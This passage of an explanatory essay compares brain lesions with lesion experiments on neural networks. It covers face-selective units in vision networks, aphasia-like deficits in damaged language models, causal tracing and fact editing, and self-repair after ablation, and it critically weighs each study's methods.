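According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network's early steps used general visual machinery and its final stages relied on parts dedicated to faces. An early lesion could therefore impair both face and object recognition, while a late one could produce a selective deficit. The split plausibly arises because the two tasks need different information. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and that those trained only on faces did poorly on objects. Edges are useful for both tasks, but a filter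 that helps to distinguish two similar noses may be of little use for telling a chair from a lamp.

Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." That is true of the design, but the training included a separate task of identifying faces. The experiment shows that a division can form inside a network without being designed in, provided that the network is trained on both tasks. It is also easier to call a filter dedicated to faces in a network with only two tasks than to say the same of part of a brain, which has thousands.

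Dobs and colleagues found that other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. This supports their general claim that training for good performance tends to produce specialisation. Because this tendency applies to many categories, it can't by itself explain why the brain has well-known areas for faces, bodies, places and words but not for most other things people recognise.

### Category units without category labels

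Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed the face task altogether. They trained a network on 1.2 million photographs without telling it what any of them showed. The program made two distorted copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently, and adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

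L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over many photographs, between output i for one copy and output j for the other, and λ is a constant. The first part is small when both copies of a photograph produce the same outputs, and the second is small when different outputs carry unrelated information. The formula does not use categories. The network learns to recognise a picture despite the distortion and to tell it apart from other pictures.

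Prince and colleagues then looked for specialised units the way neuroscientists look for specialised areas. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and picked out the units that responded significantly more to one category than to the others. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. In the same layer of an untrained network with random weights, 14.6% did, but their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

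To test whether the network used these units, they added a simple classifier that learned to identify 1,000 object categories from the network's output. It put the right category among its top five guesses 61.5% of the time. They then set every face-selective unit to zero, measured the accuracy for each category again, and did the same for the other kinds of unit.

Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it harmed most. Accuracy on the same ten categories rose by 2.4 points when the scene units were removed instead. A difference in severity between the two lesions can't explain this, because categories that lost more accuracy from one tended to lose slightly less from the other (the correlation across all 1,000 categories was −0.21).

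Picking the ten worst categories out of 1,000 raises the same worry as picking the most extreme patients out of a clinic. Prince and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing the categories with one set of images and measuring the losses with another, so luck with particular images can't account for the 53 points. That figure still covers only the worst 1% of categories, and a typical category would have lost much less.

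They also removed randomly chosen units, matching the number of face units or scene units in each layer. The losses then hardly differed between categories. Damage aimed at the specialised units produced large selective deficits, but random damage did not reveal that the network had such units, as Bullinaria and Chater had warned might happen.

### What the face units were for

The thousand categories do not include faces. Removing the face units most impaired recognition of dog breeds and of things that often appear with people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". Removing the units that preferred written words impaired recognition of insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. Removing body units impaired recognition of animals and clothes, and removing scene units impaired recognition of places and large objects.

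The label "face unit" therefore describes which test pictures excited the unit most, and the network also used these units to tell a terrier from a spaniel. Perhaps they respond to any arrangement of two eyes above a nose, which would include a dog's face. The experiment did not measure how well the damaged network could recognise human faces, so the deficit is closer to the wider trouble that prosopagnosic patients have telling similar things apart than to prosopagnosia itself.

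The more strongly a category excited a group of units, the more accuracy on that category tended to fall when the units were lesioned. The correlation between excitation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between categories. Activity predicted the units' contribution better here than in the earlier examples, where it revealed little. Prince and colleagues suggest this is because the units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so a unit can influence the next layer only when it is active.

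The face units were also linked across layers. When Prince and colleagues silenced them in the first five layers only, the sixth layer responded much less to faces than to other pictures. They conclude that training creates separable routes through the network for different kinds of image.

The units of such a route are spread over many layers and mixed with other units in each, so the route is not a local seat in the anatomical sense. To damage it, Prince and colleagues had to identify its units first and then remove them one by one. A stroke cannot select cells this way, so it could cause such a selective deficit only if the brain also grouped similar cells in one place. The short connections in Behrmann and Plaut's account would tend to produce this grouping.

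### How closely the networks match the brain

Prince and colleagues compared the network with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 515 photographs. They used the network's face units to predict activity in the fusiform face area, its scene units to predict activity in a scene area, and so on. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.58 for the face area, 0.69 for the scene area and 0.28 for the word area.

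A network trained only to identify people did worse on the face area, at 0.32. One might expect it to do better if the face area were specialized for faces and developed separately from the rest of vision. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the photographs showed all kinds of natural scenes and the face network was trained only on faces.

*Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* compares several networks with the same collection of scans, with less encouraging results. The median correlation was 0.71 between different people's category-selective areas and 0.56 between the networks and people. On a stricter measure, which compares how similar an area's responses are for every pair of pictures, the medians were 0.47 and 0.21, respectively. Removing the selective units from the calculation showed that they were neither necessary nor sufficient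 for predicting the brain areas.

Much of this disagreement may depend on how researchers use network units to predict brain responses. Prince and colleagues allowed only positive weights, and as few as possible, so that a face area's responses could not be predicted by reversing the sign of scene units' responses. This restriction is a reasonable assumption about how brain areas relate to network units, but without it, every group of selective units predicted the brain areas reasonably well, and the match between face units and face areas disappeared.

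There is more evidence that specialisation can form without labels than that it resembles the brain's. *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain* describes networks that learned without labels from a different collection of photographs, chosen to be closer to what people see. Their main patterns of response included one each for places, faces and food. Janini (2025) examined another network trained without labels and also concluded that the properties of face and scene areas can emerge from such training, but found specific shortcomings in the network's match to the brain.

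A network's training affects how specialised it becomes. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) compares a purely visual network with one also trained with language. The network trained with language had more units that preferred faces, bodies, places or words, but their preferences were weaker and less specific, and the units were less concentrated in one part of the network. Its coding was more distributed, although counting selective units alone would make it look more modular.

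### Seats that training builds

A network designed without modules can still develop them during training. Juola and Plunkett built a network with a single route so that no part would be reserved for regular or irregular words. But Dobs and colleagues also started with a network that had no part reserved for faces, and training created one. Modellers therefore need to look for modules that formed during training before they cite an undivided network as proof that opposite deficits can arise without modules.

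Plaut's reading network passes this check better than most, because both of its pathways turned out to serve both concrete and abstract words. The network that Dobs and colleagues trained is closer to the opposite case. Its later layers largely do have separate parts for faces and objects, as a neuropsychologist might infer from its deficits alone.

The existence of a specialised area also does not show that evolution produced it. Kanwisher and Katharina Dobs conclude from their experiment that a system can acquire machinery for processing faces without an innate mechanism for it. This shows only what is possible, and the brain may have acquired its own machinery differently. The case of Adam, whose brain damage at one day old left him without knowledge of living things, is evidence that some divisions between categories exist before experience.

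People invented writing about 5,400 years ago, and only a minority could read until roughly 150 years ago, so evolution has hardly had time to prepare a brain area for reading. Yet most literate adults have a word area in much the same place, and damage near it can take away fluent reading while leaving speech intact. Each reader must therefore have learned whatever specialisation that area has for written words.

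## Aphasia-like deficits in damaged language models

Some vision networks developed separate parts for faces and objects during training. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models, which pick up grammar and facts by learning to predict the next word of a text. Since 2025, several groups have damaged such models and compared the results with aphasia. Some of the damaged models produce text that closely resembles the speech of patients. How much this resemblance reveals about where language abilities are located in a model depends mainly on how the researchers chose the parts to remove and on what else the damage destroyed.

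### What researchers remove from a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to them. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the latest token to assign a probability to every possible next token.

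Each layer has two main parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head multiplies each token's numbers by three matrices of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then decides how much token i should draw on token j:

share of token j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of a query, and the sum covers token i and all the tokens before it. The head adds up the values in these proportions, and a fourth matrix writes the result to the residual stream. For example, after "the keys to the cabinet", a head could bring forward the information that "keys" is plural, so that the model continues with "are" instead of "is".

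The second part is a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. In recent models it has three matrices. The "up" matrix feeds a large set of hidden units, the "gate" matrix controls how much each unit passes on, and the "down" matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

Some models replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, known as experts. A router, a small set of trained weights, picks a few experts for each token. The name is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts a subject.

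### The main types of aphasia

Clinicians classify aphasia by whether a person speaks fluently, understands other people and can repeat what they say. The table gives four common types.

| Type | Speech | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's | Short, effortful phrases, often without word endings or small words such as "the" | Relatively good |
| Wernicke's | Fluent but with little content, and with wrong words and sounds | Poor |
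| Conduction | Fluent, with sound errors that speakers often try to correct; poor repetition | Relatively good |
| Anomic | Fluent, but with trouble finding words | Good |

These labels are only a rough guide. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) warn that people with the same diagnosis can differ greatly, and recommend comparing detailed lists of symptoms.

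Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia would make a good double dissociation to look for in language models. One damaged model would have to lose its grammar but still understand well, and another would have to write fluent sentences but understand poorly.

### Units that respond to sentences

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They counted each dimension of the stream at each layer as one unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions has 131,072 units. They then used a t-test to rank the units by how much more active they were for sentences than for invented words.

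They then set the top-ranked units to zero in ten models. As a control, they removed equally many units at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this with three different random selections. Intact models continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". The model Mistral 7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing the top 1% of its language units, but still gave the usual ending after losing 1% of its other units.

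AlKhamissi and colleagues picked out language units in language models by their activity. Removing 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language tests, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations for language units and 0.1 for random ones. The result is not circular, because they did not use the errors that followed removal to choose the units.

But removing the same number of units can do different amounts of harm, because some units matter far more than others to everything a model does. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that losing a handful of critical neurons can reduce a model's output to repetitive noise, and "foolfoolfool" looks a lot like such noise. The language units may include a few of these neurons, which a random selection would usually miss. A stricter control would remove units that matter as much to the model's predictions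 as the language units do, but respond no more to sentences than to invented words.

It is also unclear which abilities the damage spares. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show no such separation. These models receive every task in words, so a model that can't understand its input can't do any of them. The experiment therefore shows that the units are important, but not that they are dedicated to language.

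They also looked for reasoning units by comparing activity during hard and easy arithmetic, and for social-understanding units by comparing activity during stories about people with false beliefs and stories about out-of-date photographs. Removing the selected units did the expected kind of harm in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social understanding. They tested the reasoning units only on a mathematics benchmark and the social-understanding units only on a beliefs benchmark. To look for a crossover, they would have had to test both sets on both benchmarks.

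### Experts and the router

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce particular types of aphasia. They compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, to OLMo, a similar model with ordinary feed-forward layers. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts each. Its router picks 8 of the 64 for every token, so only about one billion of the model's seven billion weights are active at a time.

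To choose what to remove, they trained copies of both models on transcripts from AphasiaBank, a large collection of speech by people with and without aphasia. One copy of each model learned from 313 samples of Broca's aphasia and another from 63 samples of Wernicke's. During this training, they scored each component (an expert in OLMoE, a hidden unit in OLMo) by adding up this quantity over all its weights θ and all training steps:

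|g × θ|

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with the weight. They then returned to the original models and damaged the highest-scoring 0.5% to 2% of components, either by setting their outputs to zero or by overwriting their weights with random numbers. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of 1,024 experts.

The damaged models were tested on parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, adapted to text. The battery combines results for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score out of 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so losing about one point was enough to count as aphasia. Removing random components also lowered the score, but removing the selected ones lowered it more.

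This comparison has the same weakness as the one with random language units. The product g × θ roughly predicts how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero, so the ranking favours components that matter for text of any kind. In OLMoE, an expert receives a gradient only when the router uses it, so experts that are used more often rank higher. A random expert handles one token in eight on average, and the selected ones may handle many more. A better control would be to train a copy on the speech of healthy people and remove its highest-ranked components. If that lowered the model's score just as much, the selected components would have no special connection with aphasia.

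In OLMo, damage meant to produce Broca's aphasia and damage meant to produce Wernicke's had similar effects on the total score once 2% of components were gone. In OLMoE, the Wernicke damage lowered the total faster. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a mixture-of-experts model keeps language functions in more separate places, but the difference in total score may just mean that one lesion was more severe. A crossover would have to appear in the separate parts of the test, with one lesion mainly reducing fluency and the other mainly reducing comprehension.

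The paper illustrates the difference in kind with the damaged models' answers to "How are you today?" With Broca damage, OLMoE replied only "Yes". With Wernicke damage, OLMo replied "You are not an AI model." The first answer is short and the second is irrelevant, but one exchange can't show that either model has the other symptoms of the syndrome.

To look for links between components and grammar, Wang and colleagues also removed one component at a time and measured how well the model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In OLMo, removing the components they had linked to aphasia slightly affected many kinds of grammar, with similar results for the Broca and Wernicke sets. In OLMoE, removing the selected experts affected more specific kinds.

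They recognise that this apparent locality could come partly from the router. Removing a hidden unit in OLMo can affect every token, whereas removing an expert affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to it and whatever later depends on them. If a router sorted words by their first letter, losing one expert could impair only words beginning with P, even if every expert had learned much the same job.

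After training on patients' speech, both OLMoE and OLMo produced text that a separate classifier assigned to the intended type of aphasia 80% to 95% of the time. A model can therefore imitate aphasia without a router, but this does little to explain why lesions had more specific effects in OLMoE. Comparing OLMoE with a model whose router had assigned tokens at random throughout training would be more informative. If lesions to that model's experts had equally specific effects, what each expert had learned would explain little of the locality.

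### Damaging every layer in turn

Roll and colleagues avoided having to choose targets by damaging every layer of five small models, one matrix at a time. The models were two versions each of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 and one of Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. Each lesion zeroed a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one of the seven attention and feed-forward matrices.

The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which covers short descriptions, comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as invented words, missing word endings and unclear meaning. The experiment covered 2,528 lesions and produced 112,426 scored records.

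Attention damage and feed-forward damage were about equally harmful. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and in 59.4% after feed-forward damage. The mix of symptoms differed slightly more. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, while sound errors and false starts made up a larger share of the symptoms after attention damage. Roll and colleagues measured the overall difference as a distance:

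δ = √Σₖ (fₖ − aₖ)²

Here fₖ is the rate of symptom k after feed-forward damage, and aₖ is its rate after attention damage to the same layer of the same model. The distance was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66). Removing whole matrices raised it to 8.05 points.

The difference between feed-forward and attention damage is reliable but small. It is hardly a crossover, and at most it shows graded specialisation of the two parts. Six symptoms were noticeably more common after feed-forward damage, with the largest difference, 2.2 points, in unclear meaning. Together these six give a distance of about 3.65, nearly the whole total, which leaves less than one point for any symptom that is more common after attention damage.

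The lesions removed the same share of weights from each matrix, but feed-forward matrices usually have many more weights than attention matrices, so feed-forward lesions usually removed more. Roll and colleagues therefore also compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms or led to answers of similar length, and the difference remained. They concede that this does not match the harm perfectly in every model and layer.

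The difference had the same direction in all five models, at all four levels of damage and on 18 of the 20 prompts. It also held when a different random selection of weights was removed, when weights were replaced with their average value instead of zero, and when another program scored the answers. But the rates of individual symptoms depended on the scoring program, so the overall difference is more reliable than the rate of any single symptom.

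The effects also depended on the depth of the damage. Dropped word endings and missing small words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and sound errors and false starts were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. This pattern may not hold for other tasks. Roll and colleagues found invented words mainly after damage to the first half of the model, but in a picture-naming study of models by Yang and others, described in *Language Impairment as a Lens*, invented words followed damage to the late layers.

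Larger models were harder to disrupt. Removing a matrix from one layer of a model with seven billion weights caused no detectable symptoms. The contrast returned only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Removing 25% of the gate weights then caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with about 2% after damage to the key matrices. Neither the aphasia researchers nor AlKhamissi and colleagues removed parts from a model with more than 13 billion weights. The largest models are many times bigger, so similar damage may not affect them in the same way.

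### Searching for a lesion that causes the syndrome

*Language Impairment as a Lens* starts from the puzzle that small lesions sometimes cause very specific failures in language models, even though these models spread information over many units and can lose many of their attention heads with little harm. It searches for attention heads whose removal produces a chosen type of aphasia in 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Pythia and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.8 to 13 billion weights. Each model had to tell the Cinderella story or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, because AphasiaBank has many recordings of people doing the same.

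A classifier trained on those recordings gave each resulting text a probability of being healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, or a "model scramble", meaning a machine failure such as endless repetition or stray brackets. It classified 83.3% of unseen texts correctly, but only 38% of those by people with Wernicke's aphasia.

The category for machine failures was important. A 2025 method chose lesions by how closely the model's words matched those of patients. When the new study repeated that method, the classifier labelled 35 of 47 texts as machine failures. The older criterion even classified a story written by an undamaged model as Broca's aphasia.

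The new search has three steps:

1. Remove each attention head on its own, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier then gives to the target type.
2. Remove the heads together in that order, adding one at a time, until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Put back any heads that the lesion does not need to stay above 0.5.

The search found a lesion that produced the intended type of aphasia in 54 of 66 attempts: all 22 for aphasia of any type, 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. After losing 101 of its 1,600 attention heads, Llama 2 13B began the story of Cinderella with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." It still answered yes when asked if it knew the story. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers.

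This success is largely circular. The search keeps removing heads until the text looks like Broca's aphasia, so we can't cite the Broca-like text as evidence that those heads are responsible for grammar. Shallice's conditions for a serious counterexample rule out lesions tailored this way. The search can also try thousands of lesions to hit a single target, which is like screening thousands of patients for one strange sentence.

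A fairer test is to give the damaged models prompts that were not used in the search. If the lesions had removed something like a component for grammar, the Broca-like errors should have appeared there too. But the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to these prompts.

The lesions caused broad damage that happened to look like a particular syndrome on one prompt. Answers scored by a language model had a median of 2.7 aphasia symptoms after the lesions and none before. On 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition, the median score fell from 8.5 to 4. The two Llama 2 models had correctly answered about 70% of multiple-choice questions on world history, and every lesion reduced their accuracy to roughly the 25% expected from guessing.

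The lesions for the two syndromes also differed in size. For the Cinderella story, one Pythia model had to lose 578 of its 1,024 heads before its output resembled Broca's aphasia, but only one head before it resembled Wernicke's. Comparing such lesions can't show whether the type of symptom depends on the location or the amount of damage. The Broca result may also partly reflect the classifier's tendency to label short answers as Broca-like, including "You have to ask for it!", a complete and grammatical sentence.

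In models where the search found a lesion of each type for the same task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one, about three times as many as chance would predict overall. *Language Impairment as a Lens* concludes that the model's language functions are densely entangled. That may be true, but the search could exaggerate the overlap. In Llama 2 13B, removing any one of about 1,300 heads made no difference to the Cinderella story. These heads tied in the ranking, and the search added tied heads in order of layer. Two long searches would therefore tend to add some of the same heads, whatever those heads do.

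The study also tested whether individual heads mattered by restoring one head's normal activity while the model read the prompt. This usually stopped the aphasia-like text but rarely brought back normal speech. The classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as machine failures and 13% as healthy speech. Nearly every head in a lesion seems necessary to produce the aphasia-like text, which is partly to be expected because the search had already restored the unnecessary heads.

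Aphasia-like deficits in damaged language models may be less puzzling than they seem. A model with widely shared parts can fail in many ways, and a long search can find a failure that looks specific on one prompt. Explaining such a failure doesn't require a separate component for each syndrome.

### Imitating aphasia without damage

*Language Impairment as a Lens* also produced aphasia-like text without removing anything. Its authors gave each model transcripts of patients and of healthy speakers and recorded the activity in the residual stream at a given layer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

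v = average activity for patients − average activity for healthy speakers

The result is a direction, v, a pattern spread over many units that researchers can add or remove as a whole. In steering, they add a multiple of v while the model writes, which pushes its activity towards the pattern it has when it reads a patient's words.

Two experts labelled the steered answers from seven models. The table covers prompts that were not used to choose the steering strength or layer, and a label counts if either expert gave it.

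| Direction added | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's | 44 of 76 (58%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
| Wernicke's | 13 of 77 (17%) | 44 of 77 (57%) |

This is a clear crossover, and unlike the effects of the lesions, it holds on new prompts. But it is between two styles of writing, and it doesn't show which parts of the model grammar or meaning depends on. An actor can imitate halting speech or fluent nonsense without brain damage. The direction also has no particular place within a layer, since it runs through the whole residual stream.

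The two directions are similar. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, had a median between 0.79 and 0.90 in each combination of model and task. Most of each direction reflects the general difference between aphasic and healthy speech, and only a small part separates the two types of aphasia. For Wernicke's aphasia, adding that small part alone was still enough for the classifier to detect the type in all 22 combinations.

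If the lesions worked by pushing the model's activity along the same direction, removing that direction should restore normal speech. The study tested this by changing the activity h after every layer to

h′ = h − (h · u) u

where u is v scaled to length 1. This stopped the aphasia-like text in 53 of 54 damaged models, but in 52 of those cases it left a machine failure instead of a normal story. Removing a random direction stopped the aphasia-like text in 50 or 51 cases. Almost any disturbance was enough to push these models out of the narrow state that the search had found. The lesions and the steering thus led to similar text, but apparently in different ways.

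### Similar symptoms and different causes

A clinical syndrome is a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, so one broken sentence is weak evidence that a damaged model's deficit resembles aphasia. Roll and colleagues scored their models' answers and 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, 1,000 of them from healthy speakers, for the same symptoms.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Language model texts |
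|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The damaged models mostly repeated themselves or wandered off topic, and they almost never had the trouble finding words that is common in people with aphasia. Some of the repetition occurred because Roll and colleagues made the models choose the most probable token every time, which encourages loops.

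Symptoms also grouped together differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts scored by speech therapists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a simple description of one of the classic syndromes, while none of the 255 model texts did. Like Wang and colleagues, Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but the differences from human aphasia were much larger than these similarities.

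After the lesion, the Llama 2 model that lost track of the Cinderella story answered only 2 of the 15 short questions correctly, down from 8, and did no better than guessing on history. Its sentences were broken like those in Broca's aphasia, but it lacked the preserved comprehension that makes the syndrome selective.

Even a close match would not show that the symptoms had the same cause. A patient may leave out word endings because they are hard to pronounce, which is how some psychologists explain FCL's trouble with regular verbs. A model that only writes text doesn't pronounce words, so if it drops the same endings, it must do so for another reason.

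## Where language models hold facts, and what ablation misses

A language model can produce broken sentences for many reasons, so they are poor evidence of which part of it has failed. A single fact makes a cleaner test, because a model either continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" or it doesn't. Experiments with facts show that the places where information passes through a model, where an edit can change it and where damage removes it can differ.

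### Tracing one fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which reverses the logic of a lesion. Instead of damaging one part of a healthy model, it repairs one part of a disrupted one. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Give the model the prompt and record the activity at every token and every layer.
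2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle". The model now has little information about which building the prompt names, and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the activity from the first run. Let the later layers continue as usual, and see whether "Seattle" returns.

The effect of the restored state is

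effect = P(Seattle, noise with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noise alone)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring one state raised it to 0.4, that would recover about 43% of the loss. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information passes.

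Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. At that token, restoring the output of the feed-forward layers recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer.

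A restored state might matter only because of what later layers compute from it. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored states while keeping the feed-forward outputs at the same token as they were in the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The effect of the lowest states therefore seems to depend on the feed-forward layers in between. Meng and colleagues proposed that these middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

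### Editing a fact in the wrong place

To test this account, Meng and colleagues edited facts by changing one matrix in one layer. They treated the matrix W, with which a feed-forward layer writes its output, as a lookup table. Suppose that k is the pattern of activity for the Space Needle and v is an output that would make the model answer "Paris". Leaving out a correction for patterns that resemble one another, the edit is

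W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For the input k, the new matrix gives v. For an input whose product with k is zero, it gives the same output as before.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new, false answer more probable than the true one practically every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. Answers about similar subjects mostly stayed the same. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. But an edit works in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

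The edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made around layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect peaked. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts are stored in the middle layers. But they had compared averages over many facts. If an edit works by overwriting a fact where it is stored, a fact traced to an unusual layer should be easiest to edit in that layer.

Hase and colleagues tested this on each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. They traced many of these facts to layers that people don't usually edit. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success they could explain.

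| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing the tracing effect as well as the layer improved the prediction of edit success by only 0.1 percentage points. Edits to layer 6, the usual choice for this model, did slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

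Tracing had little chance to improve on these figures, because the edits nearly always succeeded. The average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points. The result for erasure is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most with removing it.

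Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows where information about the Space Needle is present as the model works, while editing shows where a change would alter the answer. An edit to any one of several layers can change the answer even if the fact isn't stored in any of them. Since the layers' outputs add up, a strong edit in one layer may outweigh what five or ten others contribute.

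Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This agrees with the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, although the two papers cite opposite findings about whether reordering the layers does much harm. Editing results no longer support the conjecture, because a successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, which may be equally true of a layer that never held the original fact. The tracing evidence is unaffected, but it is coarse, because researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once; Hase and colleagues restored five. Both groups used short English prompts and models with at most six billion weights.

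### When removing a part costs little

Lesions may not avoid this problem. Removing a part tests whether the model needs it, but the rest of the model may respond to the loss. Researchers measure this response using the logit, the score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A layer's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit of "Seattle". Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers remove the layer and let the later ones react.

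In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with seven billion weights on factual prompts and usually found that removing a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. They removed a layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced for other prompts. For example, after they removed the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For removals at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

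The table works through an invented case in which layer A contributes 4 units to the logit of "Seattle".

| Part | Intact model | After removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 0 |
| Later layer B | 1 | 3 |
| Later layer C | −2 | −1 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 |
| Logit of "Seattle" | 8 | 7 |

Removing A lowers the logit for "Seattle" by only 1, because B adds 2 more than before and C subtracts 1 less. Suppose the only serious rival is "Portland", with a logit of 5. The probability of "Seattle" is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%, in the intact model and 88% after the lesion. A test that counts correct answers would therefore show no deficit. If B and C had not changed, the logit would have fallen to 4 and the model would have answered "Portland".

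Removing B instead of A also leaves a logit of 7, provided the other parts don't change. A researcher who removed one layer at a time might conclude that neither A nor B contributes to the answer. Removing both leaves a logit of 4, and the model gets the answer wrong. Shapley values detect this joint effect. If A and B are the only parts considered, restoring A adds 3 when B is still missing and 1 when B has already been restored, so A's Shapley value is the average, 2. B's value is also 2, although B contributes much less than A in the intact model.

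Therefore, if removing a part causes no deficit, the part may still be doing something. Llama 2 13B could lose any one of many attention heads without changing its Cinderella story. Some of these heads may do nothing for the story, while others may do a lot that later heads can replace, and removing heads one at a time can't show which are which. McGrath and colleagues warn that important parts may be especially well protected, in which case ranking parts by the harm their removal causes would put some of the most important ones too low.

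### How much compensation, and of what kind

The figure of 70% comes from removing whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while several models read ordinary text. They measured compensation as

repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as "70% of the effect comes back".

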